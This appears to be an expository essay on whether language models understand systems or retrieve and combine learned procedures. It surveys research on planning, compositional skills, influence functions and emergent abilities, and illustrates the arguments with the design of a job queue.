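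Chance can't explain the working programs that language models write. If one token in ten were acceptable at each of 100 positions in a program, random choice would produce a working program once in $10^{100}$ tries. A more charitable reading of the claim that models are right only by accident is that next-token prediction rewards likely text whether or not it is true, so correct answers are a by-product. That describes pretraining fairly, but it doesn't fit reinforcement learning on programs that a checker runs, where training rewards correct output.

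### Approximate retrieval and the pull of probable answers

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, describes what language models do as approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns stored records, a language model generates a likely continuation token by token, so its output resembles its training text without necessarily matching any of it.

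Kambhampati thinks pattern completion works well for producing general knowledge about planning, which people then mistake for plans. Plenty of text says that a wedding needs a venue, a caterer and invitations. Whether a particular plan works depends on how the steps interact, and general advice mostly leaves that out. Similarly, whether a job queue built from separate pieces of good advice works depends on how those pieces interact.

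The early evidence came from Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30 per cent of them, and far fewer when unrelated words disguised the same puzzles. By late 2024 Kambhampati's group had found that OpenAI's o1-preview, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, solved 97.8 per cent of the plain puzzles and 52.8 per cent of a disguised version. The claim that language models can't plan therefore no longer held for plain Blocksworld, although the gap between the two versions is what one would expect from approximate retrieval.

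Kambhampati proposed pairing a model with an external checker that rejects bad plans until the model produces a good one, and he later described reinforcement learning as a way of building the checker's verdicts into the model. He concedes a lot here, because if retrieval plus checking can produce sound plans, the model's lack of understanding doesn't necessarily prevent the combined system from designing things.

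Thomas McCoy and colleagues made more precise predictions in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They reasoned that a system trained to produce probable text should do worse when the task is rare or the correct answer is an unlikely string, even if the correct answer doesn't depend on probability. Decoding a simple cipher is one such task, and GPT-4 got 51 per cent right when the answer was a probable sequence of words but 13 per cent when it was improbable.

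A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the coded message supports the correct answer 20 times as strongly as it supports some familiar phrase, but the phrase is 100 times as common in text. A model that multiplies the two ratios will prefer the phrase by 5 to 1. If it decodes the message letter by letter in writing, the support might rise to 10,000 to 1, and the correct answer then wins by 100 to 1, even though the phrase is still more common.

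When McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1 in 2024, it did much better than earlier models, especially on rare variants of common tasks. It was still more accurate when the answer was probable or the task was common, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. For design, this implies a bias towards standard solutions that weakens as models reason for longer, rather than a fixed limit.

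### What assertions in code can reveal

Bender and Koller admitted one weakness in their Java example. Real code contains unit tests, short programs that check whether a piece of code gives the expected result. A test may set `x = 3` and then assert that `x == 3`. Programmers mostly write assertions that they expect to pass, so the text contains some information about what code does when it runs. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn the meaning of Java from these assertions, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise tests. They count being equipped in this way as partial grounding.

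*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much meaning a learner could acquire from assertions. Its assumptions favor the learner, which can query whether any two expressions have the same value in any context and always gets a true answer. After finitely many queries, the learner must turn each expression into a stored representation. A second program, which can't make queries, then receives two of these representations and a context, and must decide whether the expressions are equal in that context. If its decisions are always correct, the learner has emulated the meaning of the language.

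This is possible whenever an expression has the same value wherever it appears, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all strings, shortest first, and stops at the first one that equals the expression. It represents the expression by that string's position in the list. For both "2+6" and "4+4" the learner stops at "8", so they get the same number, and the second program only has to compare numbers.

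Problems arise when the value depends on context. If we translate the proof into an example about queues, it uses a function that accepts a job if the number of jobs waiting is below some limit. Each program sets the number waiting and compares the function's result with "true". The limit never appears as a number, and there may be no limit at all.

Suppose the queue has no limit. The learner asks whether the function accepts a job with 10 waiting, with 1,000 and with 1,000,000. The answer is yes each time, and eventually the learner has to stop asking. But a queue with a limit of 1,000,001 would have given the same answers, so the learner stores the same representation for both. With two million jobs waiting, one queue accepts and the other rejects, so the second program, which relies on that representation, must be wrong about one of them. Choosing better questions won't help, because the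 limit can always lie just above the largest number tried. This is why Merrill and colleagues say that emulation can become uncomputable, meaning that no program can do it for every possible limit.

The impossibility result is real, but it depends on strict conditions. If nobody will ever have more than 1,000 jobs waiting, the learner can find the limit in about ten questions by repeatedly halving the range. The definition also allows no mistakes in any context, however unlikely. And the learner must finish asking questions before it finds out which context matters. If it could ask one more after seeing the two million jobs, it could get the answer. Merrill and colleagues say that they have proved nothing about natural language, though they think a similar result likely holds there.

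### How much a sentence leaves out

A hidden limit is one kind of missing context. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, measure missing context in bits. In their model, a speaker intends a meaning $M$ in a context $C$ and produces an utterance $U$. The context is everything other than the current utterance, including who is talking, what they can see and what they said before. $H(M\mid U)$ is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains, on average, for someone who has only the utterance. It has two parts:

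$$H(M\mid U)=H(M\mid U,C)+I(M;C\mid U)$$

The first part is the ambiguity that remains even for someone who knows the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that this is usually small, since people mostly understand each other. The second part is the ambiguity that knowing the context would remove, and a system that sees only the utterance can't resolve either part.

A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. Imagine someone who has made a best guess at the meaning and needs to learn the truth. First they need to know whether the guess was right. If the guess is right with probability $p$, that takes $H_2(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits on average. If it was wrong, they also need to know which of the other meanings is correct, which takes at most $\log_2(|\mathcal M|-1)$ bits, where $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of possible meanings. Together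 these must cover all the remaining uncertainty, and rearranging gives

$$p\le 1-\frac{H(M\mid U)-H_2(p)}{\log_2(|\mathcal M|-1)}$$

Because $p$ appears on both sides, one has to solve for it numerically.

A shop owner who writes "Build me a queue that doesn't lose orders" might want orders to survive a restart, the loss of one machine or a fire in the data centre, and she might accept a delay of a second, a minute or an hour. Her sentence therefore has nine possible meanings. If it leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about which one she means, the highest probability $p$ of identifying the right one satisfies $H_2(p)+3(1-p)=2$, where the 3 is $\log_2 8$ for the eight wrong meanings. This gives $p \approx 0.646$, so no reader of that sentence alone can identify her meaning more than about 65 per cent of the time, however much text they have learned from.

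Accuracy can be much lower than 65 per cent. Readers reach that figure only if one meaning has a probability of 65 per cent and the other eight have 4.4 per cent each. If there are instead four equally likely meanings, the remaining uncertainty is also 2 bits, but the best guess is right a quarter of the time.

Cheng and Cotterell tested the bound on Mandarin, in which speakers can leave out a pronoun that the listener can work out. They used 904,996 television subtitles, about a fifth of which dropped the pronoun, and there were 12 possible pronouns. A baseline that copied the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessed "I" was right 85 per cent of the time. The theoretical bound on accuracy was 93 or 94 per cent. They fed subtitles to six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and trained small classifiers to predict the pronoun from each model's internal activity. None of the classifiers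 exceeded the bound or did much better than the baseline.

If the easy cases are all correct, the baseline gets about a quarter of the dropped pronouns right, while the ceiling would allow about two-thirds, so the ceiling can't be what held the models back. The ceiling is also debatable, because Cheng and Cotterell count only 13 forms of utterance, one for each pronoun and one for a missing pronoun. A ceiling computed from those forms leaves out clues in the rest of the sentence, so it isn't a strict limit for a model that reads every word.

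The theorem is sound, but it isn't specific to machines. An experienced engineer who received only the shop owner's sentence would face the same 65 per cent bound. The bound limits how well anyone can tell which queue she wants, but it doesn't show whether they could build it once they knew.

### Specifications, running code and unwritten requirements

People who want a design rarely send only one sentence. A specification states what the system must do, how fast, and what may fail, so the text includes information that would otherwise be left to context. If the shop owner's specification cuts the uncertainty from 2 bits to half a bit, the ceiling rises from 65 to 94 per cent. A chat model can also ask her which failures she has in mind. Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge that added context gives a model another way to infer meaning, and leave limits of that kind to future work.

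Running code lets a model test what it designs, whereas Bender and Koller's octopus could never build a catapult and watch it throw. A model with access to a computer can start the queue, stop a worker halfway through a job, and count how often the customer paid. This supplies the inputs and outputs that Bender and Koller left out of their Java example, and lets the model make the extra query that was unavailable to Merrill and colleagues' learner. It also exposes designs that seemed coherent only because someone read them generously. Tests can still miss a failure that begins just above the largest load tried.

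Neither remedy reaches requirements that nobody has written down. For a job queue, these often include:

- how bad each failure is compared with the others, such as a late receipt and a double charge;
- what happens to a job that can never succeed, because the card has expired, for example;
- how much traffic arrives on the busiest day of the year;
- who will repair the system at night, and which tools they already know;
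- how the old warehouse software behaves when it receives the same message twice.

Some of these go unwritten because everyone at the firm knows them. They belong to the second part of Cheng and Cotterell's equation, and a new engineer learns them on the job. Others go unwritten because the customer hasn't decided yet. That uncertainty is in the first part, and no listener, human or not, can remove it. Tests don't help much in either case, because each of the nine queues the shop owner might have meant could pass every test written for it, and eight would still be wrong.

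### What the view predicts for design

The testable version of this view predicts that models will do well on designs that many people have described, but will repeat the familiar answer even when a constraint makes it wrong. For example, models should produce a nearly perfect version of the standard job queue with acknowledgements, time limits and identifiers, because manuals describe it so often.

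If the workers were moved behind a one-way link, which some high-security sites use to prevent leaks, jobs could go in but no signal could come back. The workers could not acknowledge jobs, so the queue would never receive confirmation that one had finished. A designer who followed this through would send every job several times, have the workers discard repeats by identifier, and tell the customer that losing a job is unlikely but can no longer be ruled out. If each job were sent three times and each copy had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting lost, all three copies would be lost for one job in a million on average.

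A pattern completer should instead produce the usual design, in which workers send an acknowledgement after finishing, perhaps with an early paragraph mentioning the one-way link. If McCoy and colleagues are right that models tend toward probable answers, this mistake should be most common where the standard solution is most popular, and rarer where much has been written about the unusual constraint.

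## The view that models combine procedures learned from text

The remedy for the one-way link is to send each job several times and discard the repeats, which is old advice for any unreliable channel. A model that had learned this from texts about radio could apply it to the queue without any general understanding of machines.

This possibility leads to a middle position, in which a model learns many reusable procedures from training and handles new problems by combining them. This is more than recall because the combinations can be new, but it falls short of a general understanding of systems because the model has few relevant procedures to combine when no text describes a suitable one.

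### Tracing answers to training documents

To find out whether an answer depends on a particular document, one could delete the document, train the model again and compare. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. During training, each document pushes the model's weights in some direction. If that push also makes a given answer more likely, the document gets a positive score. For a document $z$ and an answer $a$, the score is

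$$I(z,a)=\nabla L(a)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L$ lists how the loss on a text responds to a small change in each weight. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves in each direction of weight change, and its inverse amplifies the parts of a gradient that lie in directions of low curvature. For a model with billions of weights, $H$ is far too large to compute, so every practical method approximates it.

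In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions, for which it wrote out its steps. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slopes of lines. The researchers then scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, against every answer.

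For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions but only 7.4 per cent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model the figures were 30 per cent and zero. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with slope questions that used different numbers. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly lacked this overlap, so similar wording can't explain most of it. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that showed how to calculate a slope, one of them a JavaScript function containing `(y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1)`.

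We would expect this if the models had learned a procedure for slopes from texts that explain or use it. The missing answers are weaker evidence, because Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the training text, and they acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. They think this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain answers that had little influence. But in the part they searched for answers, they found a full answer to only one of the 20 arithmetic questions, and steps towards 13. For slopes and equations they found just three steps, so the method could hardly have detected retrieval on those tasks. It also left out the fine-tuning data and the model's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text.

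Influence scores can be misleading. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested them by retraining small models without the sentences that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern. For facts that a model trained on Wikipedia lost this way, only 19 per cent of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and another 66 per cent mentioned just one. Influence functions found relevant text on average, but much of it was only indirectly relevant. If the same holds for models the size of Command R, a document's absence from the top 500 is weak evidence about whether the model learned from it. The explanations of slopes near the top of the list are better evidence, but they concern one procedure at a time.

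### How a model could learn combinations it never saw

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect models to combine skills. They divide text into short pieces and assume that understanding each one takes $k$ skills, drawn at random from a long list. Their example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" refers to, a reader needs grammar, a sense of cause and some knowledge of politics. A multiple-choice question can test this understanding, and Arora and Goyal assume that errors on such questions track the model's excess loss, which is the loss beyond what the randomness of text makes unavoidable. They also rely on the experimental finding that training at ten times the scale roughly halves the excess loss.

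Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of the pieces. Because the skills are mixed at random, those mistakes can't be concentrated in a large share of the skills, so the model must be fairly good at most of them. If the pieces are then joined two at a time, up to 20 per cent of the longer pieces contain a mistake. Each longer piece uses $2k$ skills, which can be regarded as $k$ random pairs. A tenfold increase in scale brings the share with a mistake back to 10 per cent, so the argument about single skills now applies to pairs of skills, with the same numbers. Another tenfold increase extends it to groups of four.

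The guarantee depends mostly on skills being mixed at random, and real text doesn't mix them that way. Articles about retries nearly always discuss time limits and seldom discuss contract law. The guarantee also covers only typical text, and it concerns answering questions about a passage, which is easier than writing one. Arora and Goyal accept that a model may never learn many of the combinations. The theory makes it unsurprising that models handle some unseen combinations, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular unusual design is among them.

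### Skill-Mix and the counting argument

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can produce such combinations. The test picks $k$ language skills and a topic at random, then asks the model for a short text on that topic that uses all the skills. One request was for three sentences about duelling that showed self-serving bias, metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. The duellist in GPT-4's answer called victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground" and blamed any defeat on the terrain. The answer had four sentences instead of three, which GPT-4 corrected when asked to check.

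The case for novelty starts from a count. From a list of 1,000 skills, the number of ways to choose five is

$$\binom{1000}{5}=\frac{1000\times 999\times 998\times 997\times 996}{5\times 4\times 3\times 2\times 1}\approx 8.25\times 10^{12}$$

or 8.25 trillion. A training set of 10 trillion tokens contains 100 billion passages of 100 tokens. If each passage showed one set of five skills, the whole training set would cover at most 1.2 per cent of the possible sets, so the model can't have seen most of them. However, a passage that showed ten skills would contain 252 different sets of five, and 100 billion such passages could in principle cover everything. The count therefore needs an estimate of how often skills occur together.

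The real test used only 101 skills and 100 topics, so Yu and colleagues had to make that estimate. After they removed 17 common skills, the average skill appeared in at most 1.44 per cent of sentences and the average topic in 0.22 per cent. In a corpus of 50 billion sentences, the expected number that combine five given skills with a given topic is

$$0.0144^5\times 0.0022\times 5\times 10^{10}\approx 0.07$$

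So at most about 7 per cent of the combinations should appear in the corpus. GPT-4 got full marks on 12 per cent, which means at least five in every twelve of its successes were on new combinations. With six skills, at most 0.1 per cent should appear, and GPT-4 succeeded on 8 per cent.

The six-skill result is much safer than the five-skill one. Yu and colleagues used a public corpus as a stand-in for GPT-4's undisclosed training text. If the real text were ten times as large, the 7 per cent would become 70 per cent and the five-skill result would prove nothing. The six-skill bound would still be only 1 per cent. Both calculations assume that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. They also used GPT-4 as the grader and counted the best of three attempts.

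A combination of procedures that nobody has written down can still have the same effect as a familiar one. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that a sequence of operations counts as unseen only if it turns inputs into outputs in a new way. By this standard, adding 2 and then 5 is not new to someone who has practised adding 3 and then 4, because both sequences add 7.

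Skill-Mix resembles design less than its novel combinations suggest, because the skills it combines mostly don't affect one another. A metaphor in one sentence doesn't invalidate the syllogism in the next, whereas the parts of a job queue interact. *Composition Collapse* (2026) measures how often models fail a multi-step question even though they answered each sub-question correctly when asked it separately. On one family of questions about order in time, the Qwen3 model still failed 93 per cent of the four-step questions. Failure rates for questions with the same number of steps differed by up to 66 percentage points between families, so no single number of steps marks the limit. Training doesn't automatically remove the difficulty. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a small model trained by reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately usually failed problems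 that required both.

### Matched fragments and multiplying errors

The best-known case against combination is *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which represented each calculation as a graph. For long multiplication, the graph runs from the digits, through the single-digit products and carries, to the answer. GPT-4 got 59 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples showed every step.

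To explain the successes, the researchers searched the training data for each part of a calculation, together with all the steps leading to it. These fragments were much more common for problems that the model got right. They concluded that the model was matching fragments it had seen and hadn't learned the general method. But this is a correlation, and other factors could explain it. For example, numbers with many zeros could produce both common fragments and easy calculations. Stronger evidence came from four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from training. There, 82.3 per cent of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the written steps, so those answers can't simply have followed from the steps.

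Dziri and colleagues also explained why long calculations fail. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$, and a calculation that has gone wrong returns to the right track with probability $c$ at each later step. The chance $s_n$ of being right after $n$ steps is then

$$s_n=(1-\epsilon)\,s_{n-1}+c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

which settles at $c/(c+\epsilon)$. With an error rate of 1 per cent and a recovery rate of 0.1 per cent, long calculations end up right about 9 per cent of the time. Dziri and colleagues assumed that recovery would be rare because a wrong intermediate value leads to the right answer only by luck. But a model that rereads its work doesn't depend on luck. If it recovered 20 per cent of the time, the same formula would give 95 per cent.

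Later work on reasoning models supports this. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, while models that reasoned before answering had it less and could carry out much longer tasks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeated one of Dziri's tasks, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, and put the algorithm in the prompt. Accuracy still fell as the lists grew, following the curve that small random errors would produce. A model that had the right procedure but sometimes made errors would also show a decline of this shape, although *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had treated similar declines on puzzles as evidence of a fundamental limit.

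If slips are the problem, checking each step should fix it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used several model calls for each move and accepted an answer once it led by a set number of votes. If each vote is independent and has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and all the wrong votes agree, requiring a lead of four reduces the error rate to about one move in 100 million. Voting can't remove a mistake that occurs in every call, such as overlooking that a retry can charge a customer twice. A designer also has to work out which steps to check, because a design task doesn't come divided into moves as the puzzle does.

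Some of the decline came from the model abandoning a procedure it could use, rather than from slips. Sun and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to questions about matrices. As the matrices grew, the share of its reasoning spent on calculation fell from roughly 65 per cent to under 40 per cent, and guesses took up more of the rest, although the calculations it did perform became more accurate. Dziri later worked on Sun, Cao and colleagues' *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), in which reinforcement learning brought models to near-perfect accuracy on kinds of programming problem they had never solved before. The 2023 results are therefore a poor guide to what models can learn, but the 2023 study's method of separating a wrong step from a wrong value passed on by an earlier step is still useful for examining a design.

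### Retries, order and a cancelled purchase

Manuals explain acknowledgements and retries, and most also warn that using the two together produces duplicates, so a model can get that far without combining procedures in a new way. But suppose the shop adds two other familiar rules: each customer's jobs must run in order, and a job that keeps failing must go to a separate list for an employee to inspect, so that it doesn't block the others.

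A customer places an order and then cancels it. The card company is offline, so the order job fails repeatedly and the queue moves it to the list. The cancellation runs next, finds no order to cancel and finishes. In the morning an employee sees the failed job and runs it again, and the shop charges the customer for something she cancelled the night before, even though every rule worked as its manual describes. The cancellation could leave a permanent record that the order job must check before charging. Alternatively, the queue could hold all of that customer's jobs until the employee has dealt with the failed one, but this would delay her other orders.

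On the combination view, a model can find this fault if it has learned to check a design by going through the possible orders of events and does so for long enough. The work grows quickly, since eight mechanisms form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, and six separate events can occur in 720 orders. Manuals cover many of the pairs but far fewer of the larger groups.

The view therefore predicts that success will fall as more constraints interact. A fall alone wouldn't confirm it, since errors accumulate even when the constraints don't interact. If a model satisfies each of six constraints 95 per cent of the time when tested separately, independent errors would still reduce its success on all six together to 74 per cent. A result of 30 per cent would show that the interactions caused most of the failures. Adding six constraints that don't interact would provide a further comparison.

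This view also predicts that models will succeed less often as a problem moves further from documented combinations, even when the number of constraints stays the same. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) suggests a way to measure this distance. In its controlled experiments, models learned to swap one fragment for another that had the same effect, and they did so more reliably when the training data showed the equivalence in more contexts. If design works similarly, a model should readily apply the idea of numbering messages to a clinic's paper forms, because texts about banking, networks and post all describe using numbers to catch repeats. It should have more trouble applying a remedy that appears in texts about only one field.

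If a model did equally well with rare and common combinations, after adjusting for difficulty, that would be evidence against this view and for a more general grasp of how systems work. But if one of the learned procedures is a method for checking any system from its rules, the two views would differ mainly on systems whose rules the model has to discover.

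## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Suppose small models fail a design task and large ones pass it. Someone who thinks prediction leads to understanding may conclude that the jump is where a model learned the system's rules. Someone who thinks models combine procedures may conclude that the model learned the last procedure it needed, and a sceptic may suspect that the test was too coarse to detect earlier progress. To choose between these explanations, we need to know whether such jumps are real and, if so, what changes inside the model.

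### The first reports of thresholds

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues collected test results for several families of models. They looked for tasks on which small models did no better than guessing while larger ones did much better. Most of the tests relied on in-context learning from a few solved examples. These are some of the sizes at which an ability first appeared:

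| Task | Model | Parameters | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2.3\times10^{22}$ |
| The same with four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1\times10^{23}$ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1\times10^{23}$ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | $2.5\times10^{24}$ |
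| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | $8.9\times10^{19}$ |

GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test at every size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design and about three times as many parameters, later passed. Extrapolating from GPT-3's flat scores would therefore have given the wrong prediction.

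The thresholds aren't fixed, as the two kinds of addition in the table show. A model that writes out its steps can add long numbers at a tiny fraction of GPT-3's size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance and the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. They also found six tasks on which the probability that small models assigned to the correct answer rose steadily with model size, while their scores stayed near chance.

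### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), developed that complication into a general explanation. The arithmetic is the same as in janus's argument about long tasks. For a ten-token answer that earns a mark only if every token is right, independent errors give a success rate of $p^{10}$, where $p$ is the accuracy per token:

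| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens out of ten, on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by a factor of five at each step, but a graph of the last column shows almost nothing and then a leap. To connect this to size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$. With the loss in nats, the chance of getting $T$ tokens right is

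$$\text{accuracy}(N)\approx\left(e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\right)^{T}=e^{-T\,(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. Nothing in this formula changes suddenly. Small tests make the flat part look flatter still, because a model with 0.1 per cent accuracy has a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. The tests had GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answers were long, accuracy jumped as the models grew. The same outputs improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must change, add or delete to correct an answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance.

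They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92 per cent of the jumps reported there occurred under two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice rule that gives full marks if the right option is the most probable and nothing otherwise. Finally, they made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, for example by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

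This is strong evidence that many of the reported jumps came from the scoring, though it doesn't rule out real ones, as the paper acknowledges. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Predicting it would require knowing in advance which smooth measure to watch and what value corresponds to success. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

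### When the all-or-nothing score is the right one

For a job queue, the customer often cares about the all-or-nothing score. If the design depends on ten choices and a model gets each right 90 per cent of the time, about a third of its queues will work. At 98 per cent, about four in five will, so the model becomes much more useful even if its accuracy on each choice improved smoothly.

Edit distance can also be a bad measure of a design. Changing "acknowledge after finishing" to "acknowledge before finishing" alters only one word, but the queue now loses a job whenever a worker crashes. A better graded score would count how many of, say, 50 different crashes the queue survives, which would capture partial progress and still measure something the customer wants. That count is more useful for forecasting how the next model will do, while a pass/fail score for surviving every crash is more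 useful for deciding whether to use the queue.

### Thresholds in the loss

Some jumps in ability still appear when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly.

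On eight of the sets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and grade-school math problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually, with no sudden jump at that threshold.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam sets with continuous measures, and the threshold remained. One of these was the Brier score, which takes the difference between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest), squares it and adds up the results. Lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used it to show that LaMDA's jumps disappear. But a model that is certain of a wrong answer scores 2, and one that gives each of four options 25 per cent scores

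$$(1-0.25)^2+3\times(0-0.25)^2=0.75.$$

A model's Brier score can therefore improve from 2 to 0.75 just because the model becomes less confident, even if it learns no answers. Du and colleagues saw the Brier score improve before the threshold, but it got no better than 0.75 until the loss fell to 2.2. The score can improve smoothly during a period in which a model learns nothing about the subject.

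They think the four late sets are simply harder. Format can't be the whole reason, since one of the reading tests used the same multiple-choice format as MMLU and improved from the start. Long answers can't be the whole reason either, because an MMLU answer is one letter. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that the MMLU subjects with the clearest emergence were in the social sciences and humanities, which don't require long calculations.

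Du and colleagues acknowledge that the value 2.2 applies only to this text and tokenizer. They don't explain why several different tasks should share a threshold.

### Skills learned one at a time

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory of how loss could fall smoothly even though abilities appear suddenly. In this theory, a network learns skills in units called quanta, each of which it either has or doesn't have. A unit may be a single fact or an algorithm. The network learns common skills first because they lower the loss most.

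Suppose the $k$-th most common skill helps with a share $p_k$ of the tokens, and these shares follow a power law. A network that has learned the first $n$ skills still pays for all the others, and adding up what it pays gives another power law:

$$p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}\quad\Rightarrow\quad L_n-L_\infty\propto\sum_{k>n}k^{-(\alpha+1)}\approx\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is positive, $L_n$ is the loss after $n$ skills, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains after all of them. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times as large learns ten times as many. The network learns each skill abruptly, but the loss averaged over thousands of skills falls smoothly.

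Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text at different sizes. With that exponent, growing from 13 to 175 billion parameters would lower the average loss by about 19 per cent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* puts GPT-3's accuracy at adding three-digit numbers at 8 per cent with 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent with 175 billion. In Schaeffer's formula, the loss on a whole answer is minus the logarithm of the accuracy, so it would have fallen from 2.5 nats to 0.22, or by 91 per cent. Even if accuracy exaggerates the jump, addition improved far faster than prediction in general, as we would expect if addition is one skill among thousands.

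The theory also bears on nostalgebraist's worry that useful abilities might appear with a drop in loss too small to notice. If counting the jobs in a queue's log helps predict one token in ten million, and a network needs 100,000 examples to learn the skill, it will learn it after about a trillion tokens. A skill ten times rarer would take ten trillion. In principle, one could forecast when an ability will appear by estimating how often it helps predict the training text.

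Michaud and colleagues checked that the mechanism can work by training small networks on 500 made-up subtasks, some much more common than others. The average loss fell smoothly while the networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly in order of frequency. They then tracked the loss on individual tokens of real text across Pythia models of increasing size. Some tokens became predictable at one particular size, but most improved at several. That could mean that most tokens depend on many skills, or that learning isn't discrete at all. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that everything comes in units probably their riskiest. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the sudden drops in loss may have been luck.

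Later researchers have kept the idea of separate skills but disputed the order in which models learn them. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes other accounts, in which some skills are prerequisites for others. The order matters for design, which needs several skills together, as in Arora and Goyal's theory. A graded score for building a working queue will rise slowly if the necessary skills appear at widely different model sizes, and jump if they appear at similar sizes.

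### Taking away the examples

Wei's tests included solved examples in the prompt, so part of what emerged might have been the ability to learn from a prompt. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) reports over 1,000 experiments with 20 models and 22 tasks to separate that ability from others. The key comparison used GPT models that had not been trained to follow instructions, with no examples in the prompt.

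Under these conditions, only two tasks showed a clear gain that couldn't be predicted from the smaller models' results. One tested the grammar of nonsense words and the other knowledge of Hindu mythology. Scores on two more tasks rose less than five percentage points above chance. Lu and colleagues conclude that apparent emergence comes from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language, and that these models show no emergent reasoning.

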